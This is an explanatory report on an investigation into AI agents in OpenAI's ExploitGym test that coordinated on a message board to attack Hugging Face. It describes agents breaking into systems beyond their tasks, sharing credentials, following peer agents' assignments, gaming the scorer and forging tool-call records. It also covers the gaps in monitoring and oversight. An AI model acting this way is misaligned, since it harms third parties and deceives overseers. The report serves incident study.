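| July 19 | ExploitGym agents were misusing the service again | Perhaps the Hugging Face disclosure, but nothing specific connected them yet | The credentials, hostname and storage account matched |

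The clearest missed link is between the alerts of June 27 and July 5, which even a simple comparison of their features would have connected. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp its importance, when they handled the second alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also lists the June alert and the May sighting among the missed warnings.

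Connecting those alerts would have given OpenAI a good reason to keep the test switched off after July 6. It couldn't have revealed a link to Hugging Face, because the attack hadn't happened yet.

By July 16, the evidence was on OpenAI's own server. OpenAI's agents had just taken over an internal service, so searching the server would have been a sensible precaution, even though many other companies' agents could also have been responsible. A search would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have led OpenAI to stop the test before July 19, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

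Other claims about earlier detection rely more on hindsight. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company expanded that system after learning what the agents had done, and it doesn't say how often the system raises false alarms during ordinary tests or how many other alerts its security tools raised in June. Agents in a hacking test are likely to set off many alerts, so it is hard to tell how much a port sweep should have stood out.

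### Rebuilding the events from messages and transcripts

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two sources. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After joining the fragments, they counted more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

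OpenAI chose the transcripts with keyword searches. It first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses and internal systems. Such a search finds agents that took part but can miss the ones that influenced them. In a random sample of messages, the investigators found 15 about the attack but could trace only three of them to a writer in this set. OpenAI later traced six, and its larger check suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

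OpenAI then searched all ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for references to the message board and found 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. Choosing agents by what they had encountered is a better basis for tracing causes than choosing them by what they later did. But the search left out agents that never found the board, so the investigators had no comparison group for measuring its effect.

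They used language models to find the tool call that wrote a message and the later steps where other agents read it and reacted. The models also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. Matching a writer to a reader shows that information passed between two agents. The rating is only a model's judgement of the message's effect, since nobody reran the reader without the message.

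### Testing the reconstruction

To check the coverage of the final set, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files. For 93 of them, a model found the exact action that wrote the message. For six more, it found the probable agent but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. It couldn't identify the writer of the last one.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Identifying 99 agents out of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 95% to almost 100% for the first figure, and 93 out of 100 gives about 86% to 97% for the second. The sample came from the main board, so it doesn't cover messages the agents exchanged elsewhere, which the investigators believe were a small minority.

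The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time in a tool result, then estimated the times in between by counting transcript entries. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:30 at entry 160, the estimated time for entry 120 would be 10:10, because it is a third of the way along. But if one of the first 20 entries was a command that took 20 minutes, the true time would be about 10:23.

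In about 139,000 tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But these tests overrepresented stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times they had read from tool results were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten they had estimated were accurate to within a few minutes.

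An error of a few minutes in estimated times can reverse the apparent order of two agents' actions. If one agent posts an idea at about 08:10 and another acts on the same idea at about 08:12, those estimates don't show which agent had it first. A transcript in which the second agent reads the post before acting does show the order, even if the estimated times are wrong.

### Nine runs and one coordinator

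One agent spent much of its time assigning work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine (30%, 95% interval about 17% to 48%) had at some point received assignments that originated with this coordinator.

This figure for the coordinator's reach doesn't show how many agents attacked Hugging Face because of the coordinator. Most of the coordinator's assignments concerned ways to fool the scorer, and it wasn't one of the main organisers of the attack. An agent could also ignore an assignment, or do the same work without being asked. Naming the coordinator as the cause of all nine agents' later actions could therefore produce several false links.

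### Missing, false and misread evidence

Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown number end early. These gaps matter most when a trace depends on a single message, because the missing part might show an agent reading that message, or having the same idea on its own earlier.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false records of tool calls, which agents created while testing ways to mislead the scorer. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed some known cases, and a more thorough forgery might have left no trace. In the affected transcripts, a recorded command isn't proof that the agent ran it, so an investigator needs a second record, such as Hugging Face's logs.

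OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. However, Wijk and colleagues found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different logs or runs, but neither report resolves the discrepancy.

The investigators also had to rely on AI analysts because there was so much material, and these analysts wrote more than a thousand pages. One analyst missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to a private code repository without making clear that the agent had disguised it. The analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

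The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected it. They checked selected passages by hand and considered a full manual investigation impossible in the time they had.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration during it. The questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, and what the agents did to OpenAI's systems after July 13. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

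Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes complaints that six days on site were too few and the scope too narrow. Critics also asked why OpenAI hadn't stopped the test when it discovered the message board. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argues that nobody should call the investigation truly independent, because METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to get access to future incidents. The commenter praises the investigators' work but objects to the terms of the investigation.

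The investigators describe their access more favourably. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the report notes. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) calls the data and interviews an excellent precedent.

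But Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. The extra visits support both sides, since they show that OpenAI cooperated and that the original two days would have been far too short. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool-call records.

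### Working back to the causes

The attack traces back through several agents. On the afternoon of July 11, one agent gained the ability to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others had already joined the attack that day, after an agent shared a way to obtain private data. The agent that discovered this method had found working credentials the day before. On July 9, the agent that started the board had asked the others for such credentials. It had started the board because it judged its own task impossible.

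The link between the request and the discovery of the credentials is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that found the credentials was carrying out an assignment from a third agent. They base this partly on a name in its reasoning. They couldn't check this inference because they added it after leaving OpenAI's offices.

This chain suggests two candidate causes, the messages and the impossible tasks. Training for persistence is a third. None of them has been shown to meet the strictest standard, dependence:

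| Candidate cause | Strength of link | Test for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from other agents | Possible flow, well documented in individual runs | Restore a run and remove the messages |
| Tasks that agents couldn't solve as set | Possible flow, with a strong pattern across runs | Give the same agents solvable tasks and equal time |
| Training for persistence | Co-occurrence, with suggestive evidence from training | Train a comparable model without it |

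#### Messages from other agents

Other agents used credentials and methods from the messages, which is good evidence that information flowed between agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

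A language model also labelled the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The investigators had no time to check these labels, and a stated motive may not be the real one.

Without the July board, far fewer agents would probably have attacked Hugging Face, because most would have had to find the credentials and methods themselves. But in May, an agent in a separate training run had taken the first step without the board, using a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. So it is hard to say what any one agent would have done without a particular message.

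#### Tasks that agents couldn't solve

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, in OpenAI's tests. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

That difference is striking, but it concerns discussion on the board, not participation in the attack. Agents have more reason to ask for help when they are stuck, and they may spend longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find the board. An unsolved task also isn't necessarily impossible. The pattern makes it likely that difficult tasks drew agents to the board, but it doesn't show that any particular agent would not have attacked Hugging Face if given an easier task.

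#### Training for persistence

About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. That share alone doesn't show whether the model was more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. If 95% of all the agents in the test used the persistent model, it would have been no more likely to attack.

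OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board, but a larger budget gives any agent more chances to find it, whether or not its training made it persistent. The training records are more informative. During one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and their unauthorised communication became more serious. OpenAI had sometimes accidentally rewarded such behaviour. This is evidence that training played a role, but it doesn't separate the effects of persistence, teamwork and the accidental rewards.

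#### The tests that are missing

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to measure their influence. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the incident.

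OpenAI ran one experiment that resembles a counterfactual test. It gave agents the instructions and surrounding software that its public products use, and their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary tests. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how OpenAI sets up the agents. The experiment doesn't show which part of the setup matters, or whether the change would have stopped agents that were already reading the board in July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents, which makes the comparison difficult for outsiders to repeat.
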